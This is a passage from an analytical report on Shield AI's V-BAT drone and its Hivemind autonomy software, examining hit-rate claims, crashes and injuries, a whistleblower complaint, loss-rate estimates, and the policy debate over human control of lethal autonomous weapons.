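The only stated basis for the 75 percent figure is company data. Tseng did not say how many launches it covered, which weapons were included or what counted as a hit. His statement was also narrower than the headline claim: "The best autonomous weapons right now have Pks north of 75%." Pk stands for probability of kill, the chance that a weapon destroys its target. If the figure describes only the best weapons, comparing it with GPS-guided munitions in general exaggerates the improvement.

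The hit rate also depends on whether Shield AI counts every launch or only the drones that reach the target area, since defenders shoot some down on the way. A small sample would make the rate uncertain too. If 15 of 20 launches hit, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent. Even 51 percent would be far above 5 percent, so onboard guidance plausibly helps a great deal under jamming, but nobody outside the company can check how much.

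### At sea

The U.S. Coast Guard awarded Shield AI a surveillance contract worth up to $198 million in July 2024. It covers everything from installing the equipment to removing it. The Coast Guard plans to explore using V-BATs on cutters with small flight decks or none.

*V-BAT* (2026) is an interview on Shield AI's website with Jeff Mabry, the new head of the V-BAT program. He says the Coast Guard credited the drone in 2025 with intercepting $5 billion worth of drugs. Ships and boarding crews also take part in such seizures, so the sum doesn't measure the drone's contribution alone. Mabry adds that the V-BAT operates with all seven Marine expeditionary units, which sail aboard Navy ships. The Navy chose the aircraft for a prototype project in 2021.

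Frontex (2026), the European Union's border agency, reports that in a trial with the Italian Coast Guard, two V-BATs flew 150 hours in 19 days from a patrol vessel in the central Mediterranean, finishing the planned hours two days early. At their busiest, they flew a combined 20 hours a day. They reached 150 kilometers from the ship, and in a rescue exercise one found a small inflatable boat.

Two contractors, Global SAT and Shield AI, flew the aircraft, so the trial shows what experienced crews can do but not how easily a coast guard could take over the flying. Frontex had not yet done its full evaluation when it published these results in July.

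The flights also needed permission from Italy's aviation authority. Shield AI (2026) describes the approval, known as SAIL III, as the highest level Europe has issued so far on its six-level scale for assessing the risk of drone operations. The approval covers only particular procedures in a particular area.

### V-BAT Teams

In October 2023, Shield AI announced V-BAT Teams, in which one operator directs several drones and Hivemind coordinates them. Drones can also fly at the same time without coordinating, each with its own operator. AFWERX, an Air Force office that helps startups develop military technology, has funded the work on V-BAT Teams.

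In a statement to the US Senate, Brandon Tseng said that no company except Shield AI had "launched a swarming product" for an aircraft with an official military designation. A product may be launched long before a military unit uses it. In June 2025 Ryan Tseng told CSIS that swarms were still rare in combat because developers first had to put a great deal of effort into replacing GPS. Neither brother mentions a team of V-BATs under one operator in his account of the missions in Ukraine.

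Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* describes trials in which a V-BAT sent a new target position to a Destinus Hornet drone. The Hornet then replanned its low-altitude route and avoided threats that appeared along the way. Several Hornets also practiced a synchronized attack from different directions, while an operator chose the targets and decided whether to engage. These planned tests don't establish that any military routinely uses V-BAT Teams.

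### Two hand injuries

In April 2024, a V-BAT tipped over during a test with the US Navy. A serviceman rushed to catch it and grabbed the propeller, which cut off the tops of three fingers. According to a summary of the Navy's investigation that Mathews obtained, it took 45 minutes to reach the emergency services because of a poor signal. Shield AI says one of its employees, trained in combat first aid, treated the man immediately and then began driving him to the nearest medical facility.

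The Navy redacted most of its findings. In those it released, it said that the preflight briefing gave too little instruction on emergencies and that training for a tip-over included no practical exercises. V-BATs, including those already in operational use, stayed on the ground for two weeks. The aircraft's ability to tip over and the crew's lack of practice are airframe and training problems that would be dangerous even without AI on board.

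Shield AI put a warning on the duct, required hands-on practice and later introduced unassisted takeoff and landing. In 2025 Ryan Tseng called the resulting aircraft "tip to tail, just a radically better airplane".

Jeans reports in *Drone crashes and severed fingers* that another V-BAT accident occurred on May 12, 2026, when a propeller caught the hand of a Romanian Navy official during Shield AI training on a boat off Texas. The propeller severed two of her fingers and fractured a third. Surgeons operated twice to reattach them, but her condition worsened, and she was still in a military hospital on May 25.

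Shield AI blamed "a violation of established safety procedures" and ruled out a product defect, but did not say what the violation was. Romania's defense ministry said it was too early to assign fault, and its $30 million contract for V-BATs remained in force. Shield AI had changed the aircraft so that nobody needed to be near it at takeoff or landing. Someone may well have broken a rule, but the company has not explained why a trainee's hand was within reach of a turning propeller.

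### Crashes and a near-collision

Two people told Jeans that crashes during testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet in 18 months. Shield AI did not comment on that figure, but said its customers had experienced only 10 "operational mishaps" since the upgrade in early 2025.

Both numbers can be true because they cover different fleets and different events. Mabry told Shield AI's interviewer that a mishap is any event that involves injury or property damage or requires a repair, and that most V-BAT mishaps cause only minor damage. The 10 customer mishaps could therefore include several crashes or none. It is also unclear who counts as a customer, since Shield AI operates the aircraft under nearly all its American military contracts.

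Jeans reports that one V-BAT crash-landed on a runway during a NATO-led event in Portugal in September 2025, and that another crashed in Texas and started a grass fire that burned more than 40 acres. The Texas crash was one of a series that led Shield AI to pause flights for several weeks in February 2026 while it looked for the causes.

Shield AI does not appear to have published its findings. General Atomics, a competitor, was more open about the crash of one of its uncrewed jets two months later. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) reports that the head of the company's aircraft business attributed the crash to a fault in a newly designed autopilot.

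In July 2025, Shield AI was testing a system meant to keep V-BATs from colliding with other aircraft. Two employees flew a Cessna close to the drone with one employee's young son on board. They had to steer out of its way when they realized that the V-BAT had not detected them. Tests like this are meant to find such failures, which is a good reason not to bring a child. Of the accidents and close calls that Jeans reports, this one is the most relevant to the aircraft's autonomy.

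### The whistleblower complaint

Jacob Miller, a former product manager, accuses Shield AI of hiding the V-BAT's problems. In May 2026 he filed a complaint with the Labor Department's Office of Administrative Law Judges and a lawsuit against the company and one of its senior directors. In both, he alleges that Shield AI fired him for raising safety concerns.

In his complaint, which Jeans reviewed, Miller alleges that Shield AI falsified or removed data in the internal reports it writes after each crash. He alleges that the company then used the altered data to help win contracts with the Navy's aviation command and with Greece, Japan, Norway, Taiwan and Ukraine. He also alleges that during one test the company told the Greek military that a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it.

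Shield AI says the claims "lack merit" and that it will defend itself vigorously. Ukraine declined to comment, and the other militaries did not respond. Shield AI had hired the law firm Littler Mendelson in 2025 to look into complaints about air safety and a hostile work environment, but Reuters could not determine what the firm concluded.

As of early December 2026, neither a court nor the Pentagon appears to have issued findings on the allegations. Some of the buyers Miller named are still buying V-BATs. In August, Taiwan began a program to acquire 280, and Greece ordered more in November. These purchases don't settle whether the reports were accurate, but the original crash data would if it comes out in the case.

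### Calculating a loss rate

Military services commonly express accident rates per 100,000 flight hours. Shield AI told Jeans that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019, which gives:

50 losses ÷ 18,000 hours × 100,000 ≈ 278 losses per 100,000 hours

The flight hours are counted from 2019, but the losses cover only 18 months, so if both figures are correct, the loss rate for those months was higher. If V-BATs flew half of their total hours in that period, for instance, the rate would be about 556. The total also appears to include customers' flights, while all 50 losses came from the company's own fleet.

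The successful Frontex trial does not rule out a loss rate this high. At 278 losses per 100,000 hours, V-BATs would fly 150 hours without a loss about two-thirds of the time.

Comparing the rate with that of a fleet in routine service would be unfair, however. Test crews deliberately fly unproven parts and software to find their faults, and trainees make mistakes. Short flights also push up the hourly rate, because they pack more takeoffs and landings into each hour. Mabry's total of 13,000 missions works out to about 1.4 hours per mission, for an aircraft that can fly for 12. (He also cites more than 10 "flight operations" a day since 2019, which would make over 23,000, so he must be counting something other than missions.)

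Official accident statistics may leave out losses like these. The Pentagon's most serious accident category generally starts at more than $2 million in damage, about twice the price of a V-BAT.

Testing only partly excuses the losses. Some occurred in training, and militaries were already buying the upgraded V-BAT while Shield AI was losing a quarter of its own.

Mabry points to a lifetime readiness rate of more than 98 percent and a perfect record in Navy audits, but neither measures how often the V-BAT crashes. Readiness measures how often an aircraft is available to fly, so a loss may barely affect the figure if the company replaces the wrecked drone quickly. Audits are a useful check on a company's procedures.

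An engine failure, an operator's mistake and a navigation error can all destroy a V-BAT, but only the navigation error would be evidence against Hivemind. There is no public breakdown of the 50 losses by cause, so they are strong evidence of problems with the aircraft or how the company flies it, but weak evidence about Hivemind. The causes also matter for the X-BAT, which is expected to use the same flight controls, according to a company presentation that Reuters reviewed. When Jeans asked whether this worried the Pentagon, a spokesperson cited its mandate to "embrace risk, break things, and deliver capabilities at speed and scale".

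## Shield AI's position on lethal decisions and the replies to it

Brandon Tseng says that only a human should make the decision to use lethal force. His company sells software that steers attack drones into their targets after jamming has cut them off from their operators. Whether that software is consistent with his position depends on what he means by "the decision", and his statements since 2023 support different readings.

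### From "inevitable" to "100% a human decision"

In July 2023, Shield AI's general counsel, a former Marine attack-helicopter pilot, wrote in *AI Engineering and the Ethics of War* that the company's focus was "not on automating lethality, but rather on resilience" (Carlson, 2023). By this he mostly meant keeping reconnaissance drones working under jamming. He also called the weaponization of autonomous systems inevitable and said it had already happened. His example was the anti-ship Tomahawk missile, which the Navy fielded in the 1980s and which could search for Soviet ships and attack them. He called it arguably the first operational fully autonomous weapon.

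That December, Tseng (2023) repeated the passage almost word for word in *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security*. He added that people had doubted the missile at first but it was now "a generally trusted technology". However, the Navy had retired the anti-ship version in the 1990s without ever firing it in combat.

Tseng also asked Congress for "appropriate regulatory waivers" for AI used in national security. He wanted Congress to follow a recent executive order on AI that exempted some national-security uses. He praised the Pentagon's weapons rules and was not seeking an exemption from them. His other main request was for programs to budget for autonomy software from the start, as they do for an engine. The Pentagon claimed to be spending $4 billion on AI, he wrote, yet he saw almost no established programs built on it.

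In September 2024 he told TechCrunch that American weapons would never be fully autonomous. "Congress doesn't want that," he said. "No one wants that." Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide* quotes the TechCrunch report at length. TechCrunch took "fully autonomous" to mean that an algorithm makes the final decision to kill someone. His claim that no one wants such weapons is hard to reconcile with the Tomahawk example, since the Navy evidently wanted a missile that could pick out a ship by itself.

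By 2026 he held that the lethal decision is "100% a human decision". He told Masters of Scale that this was the policy of Shield AI, the United States and NATO. Once a person has decided, he said, the system helps carry out the "commander's intent", a military term for the purpose behind an order, which subordinates pursue even when circumstances change. He compared the safeguard to an on-off switch. He said that his Tesla will never decide to fly, and that a weapon will not make lethal decisions "if humans have not allowed them to do so". This leaves open the possibility that humans could allow it, and he did not say when they might properly do so.

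### Directive 3000.09

Tseng's description of American policy is stricter than the policy itself. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), which replaced a 2012 version in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that Tseng quoted correctly to the Senate. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander may exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target before launch, and the directive does not require anyone to approve each strike.

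The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers certain defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision.

"The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to an explanation that Breaking Defense quoted when the directive was released. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. A ban on all autonomous weapons would also cover missile defenses, which may have too little time to wait for a person's approval.

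A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He warned of friendly fire and harm to civilians, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

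Michael Horowitz, the former official who worked on the 2023 version, is less worried, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person approves each attack, so the official, like Tseng, makes the rule sound stricter than it is. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December.

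### When jamming cuts the link

These definitions start to matter with LUCAS, the low-cost attack drone for which the Pentagon chose Hivemind. It costs about $35,000 and is a copy of Iran's Shahed-136. American forces first used it in combat, without Hivemind, in the opening attack on Iran on February 28, 2026. Hivemind is supposed to let one operator direct a group of the drones. Shield AI (2026) says that "humans remain in control of strike decisions" while the software handles navigation, coordination and execution.

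Newdick (2026), in *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*, reports that the operator can override the group at any time. Some of the drones carry satellite terminals and can relay messages to the rest. Both the override and the relay need a working link. Tseng himself told War on the Rocks that weapons relying on a live video or control link will "simply fail" when China cuts communications. If he is right, the ability to approve a strike just before impact would be among the first things operators lost in a war with China.

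Suppose a commander authorizes an attack on mobile missile launchers inside a ten-kilometer square during the next hour. After the drone takes off, jamming cuts its communications link. Its camera picks out a vehicle, the software classifies the vehicle as a launcher, and the drone dives into it. The commander decided that launchers in that area were worth attacking, but the software alone identified this vehicle as one, and no person saw it before the drone struck.

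Tseng would say that a human made the lethal decision. He told Newdick that the AI helps to fulfill a decision "in the same way, once you decide to launch a cruise missile". That comparison suits a missile flying to a building someone has chosen better than it suits this case, because nobody had found the launcher when the drone took off. The closer precedent is the anti-ship Tomahawk, which Tseng called fully autonomous in 2023. His statements are consistent only if the weapons that "no one wants" are a narrower group, such as weapons that start an attack nobody ordered, which few people are proposing to build.

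How much the commander decided also depends on what else is in the square. Suppose, hypothetically, that it contains two launchers and 200 other vehicles, and that the software recognizes 95 percent of launchers and mistakes 1 percent of other vehicles for launchers. On average it will flag 1.9 launchers and 2 other vehicles, so about half of its targets will be wrong. With only 10 other vehicles in the square, about 5 percent will be wrong. The same software can therefore be fairly safe in an empty desert and terrible near a busy road, and a commander who doesn't know which kind of area the square covers has not made much of a decision.

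Shield AI's published hit rates don't show how often the software picks the wrong object, because a drone that dives into a school bus has still hit what it aimed at. The rates also disagree with each other. Trimble reports Ryan Tseng's figure of at least 75 percent, while Tseng's brother told Newdick that attack drones in Ukraine had gone from hitting one time in ten to "10 out of 10".

Under Directive 3000.09, the drone is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review if "launchers in this square" counts as a specific group that the operator selected. If the group is too loosely defined, the drone is autonomous. Under the 2012 version of the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft that lost its communications link could not select targets that no operator had chosen. That rule does not specify how precisely the operator must choose.

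Many critics use a different standard, "meaningful human control". In 2015, more than 3,000 robotics and AI researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond such control, but the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) points out that they did not define the term. Some advocates want human oversight until the point of impact. Perry World House's *Wartime Kill Switch* contrasts this position with the case for letting AI finish a mission that a person has started. The attack on the launcher does not meet the requirement for oversight until impact, but it would meet a looser standard if the commander knew the area well, set tight limits and had good evidence of how often the software makes mistakes.

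A group of drones is harder to supervise than one drone, even when the communications link works. If 20 drones each find a target within the same minute, one operator has an average of three seconds for each target.

Engineers can program a drone to abandon its attack when it loses contact, or to strike only targets an operator has already confirmed. Neither Shield AI nor the Pentagon appears to have explained which of these LUCAS will do. The demonstration planned for fall 2026 would have been a good opportunity to show this, but no results appear to have been published by early December. In May, a Pentagon official called the work an "initial step to integrate and assess" the software, according to Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy*.

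### Luckey's landmine

Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, answered the moral objection more bluntly. Five days after Tseng said "no one wants that", Luckey asked an audience at Pepperdine University "where's the moral high ground in a landmine" that can't tell a school bus from a Russian tank. He was arguing that armies already use weapons that kill without a human decision at the final moment, and that smarter weapons could avoid hitting the bus.

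The argument is good against anyone who accepts landmines but rejects smarter weapons. It is much weaker against people who reject both, and most countries have joined a treaty banning antipersonnel mines (though not the anti-vehicle mines in his example). The argument also doesn't show that software is better than a person with a camera feed, only that it is better than a landmine.

An Anduril spokesperson said afterward that Luckey did not mean robots should be programmed to kill on their own. Luckey has since gone further, saying in a television interview that life-and-death decisions are too important "to not apply the best technology available" (Thubron, *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*). On that view, the decision should go to whichever performs better, a person or a machine. Tseng, by contrast, treats the human decision as a moral requirement, so he ought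 to keep it even if the software became more accurate.

Tseng and Luckey would probably agree about the launcher, though. Both accept that a person can order the attack and leave the drone to finish it. Tseng calls this a human decision, while Luckey might call it using the best technology. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes the lack of a settled meaning for the term "autonomous weapons", and the founders' different descriptions are a fair example of this problem.

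### The critics and the replies

Human Rights Watch argued in a 2015 report, *Mind the Gap*, that autonomous weapons would make it hard to hold anyone responsible for unlawful killings, because a commander may not have intended or foreseen what the weapon did and a machine can't stand trial. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, objects that such weapons reduce people to data. In October 2023 the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly asked states for specific prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*.

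These objections apply to a kind of weapon, not to Shield AI in particular. In 2021 the Red Cross called for a ban only on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and those that target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area and duration, and a person able to step in. The attack on the launcher could meet those limits, but jamming prevents a person from stepping in.

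The Pentagon says the operator and the chain of command are responsible, whatever the software does. That position doesn't establish that a court could convict a commander who had reasonable grounds to trust the weapon.

Carlson replies that an intelligent weapon gives its operator more ways to limit harm to civilians. He fired Hellfire missiles that occasionally missed, and he chose their flight paths so that a miss would endanger as few people as possible. An operator could tell an intelligent weapon to hit a location only if it confirms an enemy vehicle there, and to abort otherwise. The software in this example is an extra safeguard because it can only call off an attack on a place that a person chose. But a drone that searches for its own target can also make mistakes that no person would have made.

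Tseng's best evidence that the American military takes care comes from Predator drone missions. For every Hellfire strike, he told Masters of Scale, his side called off 25 missions because of the risk to civilians or doubts about who was inside a building. But those judgments depended on analysts watching the target. A drone out of contact can call off an attack only for reasons its programmers or operator thought of beforehand.

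Human checks can also fail. According to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran early in the 2026 war, reportedly because outdated data labeled it a military site. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it. If a person has no time to examine a target before approving it, the approval does little beyond making someone responsible for the decision.

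Shield AI attracted wider attention in July 2023 through Netflix's documentary *Unknown: Killer Robots*, which shows the company's Nova quadcopter exploring buildings without a pilot, alongside warnings about weapons that choose whom to kill. Carlson's essay, published three days before the film, dismissed "killer robots" as a phrase that attracts clicks. That was a fair objection for Nova, which is an unarmed scout. But by May 2026 Shield AI had shipped hundreds of AI pilots for attack drones to Ukraine, which makes his defense much less convincing.

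A more serious problem is that Shield AI can't easily enforce its own policy. Masters of Scale's interviewer asked how far the company monitors whether customers use its technology for a just mission. Tseng answered that customers may choose not to share what happens on a mission, and that the State Department governs exports. Shield AI earns most of its revenue abroad, and some customers build their own AI pilots. The company may therefore never learn whether a foreign military kept a human in charge of lethal decisions, as Shield AI's policy calls for.

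The investor Jaan Tallinn made a broader complaint about the industry at a 2024 conference in Vienna, saying that Silicon Valley's incentives "might not be aligned with the rest of humanity" (Fortune, 2024). Tseng says that "the greatest victory requires no war" and rejects the idea that unrest is good for defense companies.

### Would a million drones prevent a war?

He argues that delay is dangerous because China is advancing quickly and large drone forces would deter it from attacking.

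Tseng's evidence about China is stronger on industrial production than on military AI. He told War on the Rocks that China has two to three times America's industrial capacity and installed nearly ten times as many industrial robots in 2024. On military AI, he admits that "it's really hard to tell" and says America still leads, but he believes China is improving faster, citing classified data.

He has also changed his account of China's intentions. In 2023 he told senators that America's enemies did not hesitate to leave their AI without guardrails. By 2026 he was saying that even adversaries claim to want people to keep making lethal decisions. An agreement to slow the arms race may be possible if they mean it, but if they don't, what they say doesn't support his claim that everyone shares the policy.

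Tseng "promises" that Putin would not have invaded if Ukraine had put hundreds of thousands of drones on its border a week earlier. Such a force would certainly have increased Russia's losses, but deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, and Russia badly misjudged the resistance it would meet. Iran is a counterexample, since it designed the Shahed drone and built large numbers of them, and the United States and Israel attacked it anyway, using copies of the Shahed. Tseng also predicts that every modern military will announce a million-drone force within five years, in which case aggressors will have them too.

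Cheap drones might make war more likely. Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of the process makes it easier to kill people, and so "easier for you to go to war". Newdick describes swarms that act faster than an enemy can react. That speed is an advantage in battle, but it also leaves leaders less time to find out whether an attack was a mistake. Tseng would reply that his systems do only what people have allowed, but this doesn't help much if two sides have each allowed their drones to respond to the other's.

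The claim about delay is the most persuasive of the three when it concerns navigation, because an air force whose drones crash under jamming should fix that soon. Tseng goes further and compares the competition to the race for the atomic bomb, in which the German program turned out to be far behind America's. But the need for drones that fly without GPS does not settle whether they should choose targets without a person. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anduril, addresses that harder question by imagining a war in which Chinese weapons fire by themselves while an American has to "press the button every time".

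### The 2026 bills

Congress has begun to consider requiring human involvement by law. As of June, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from the directive, and the bill doesn't explain it. The bill would also bar AI from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

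Three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous weapon, but would exempt missile defenses. Because these are alternatives, a commander who set the weapon's limits before launch might satisfy the requirement without approving the particular strike.

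Another clause, which could matter more for LUCAS, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI for the first five years. If that covers targets the drone finds itself, it would rule out the attack on the launcher, because nobody can verify a vehicle that the software finds after the link is lost. Shield AI does not appear to have commented publicly on either bill.
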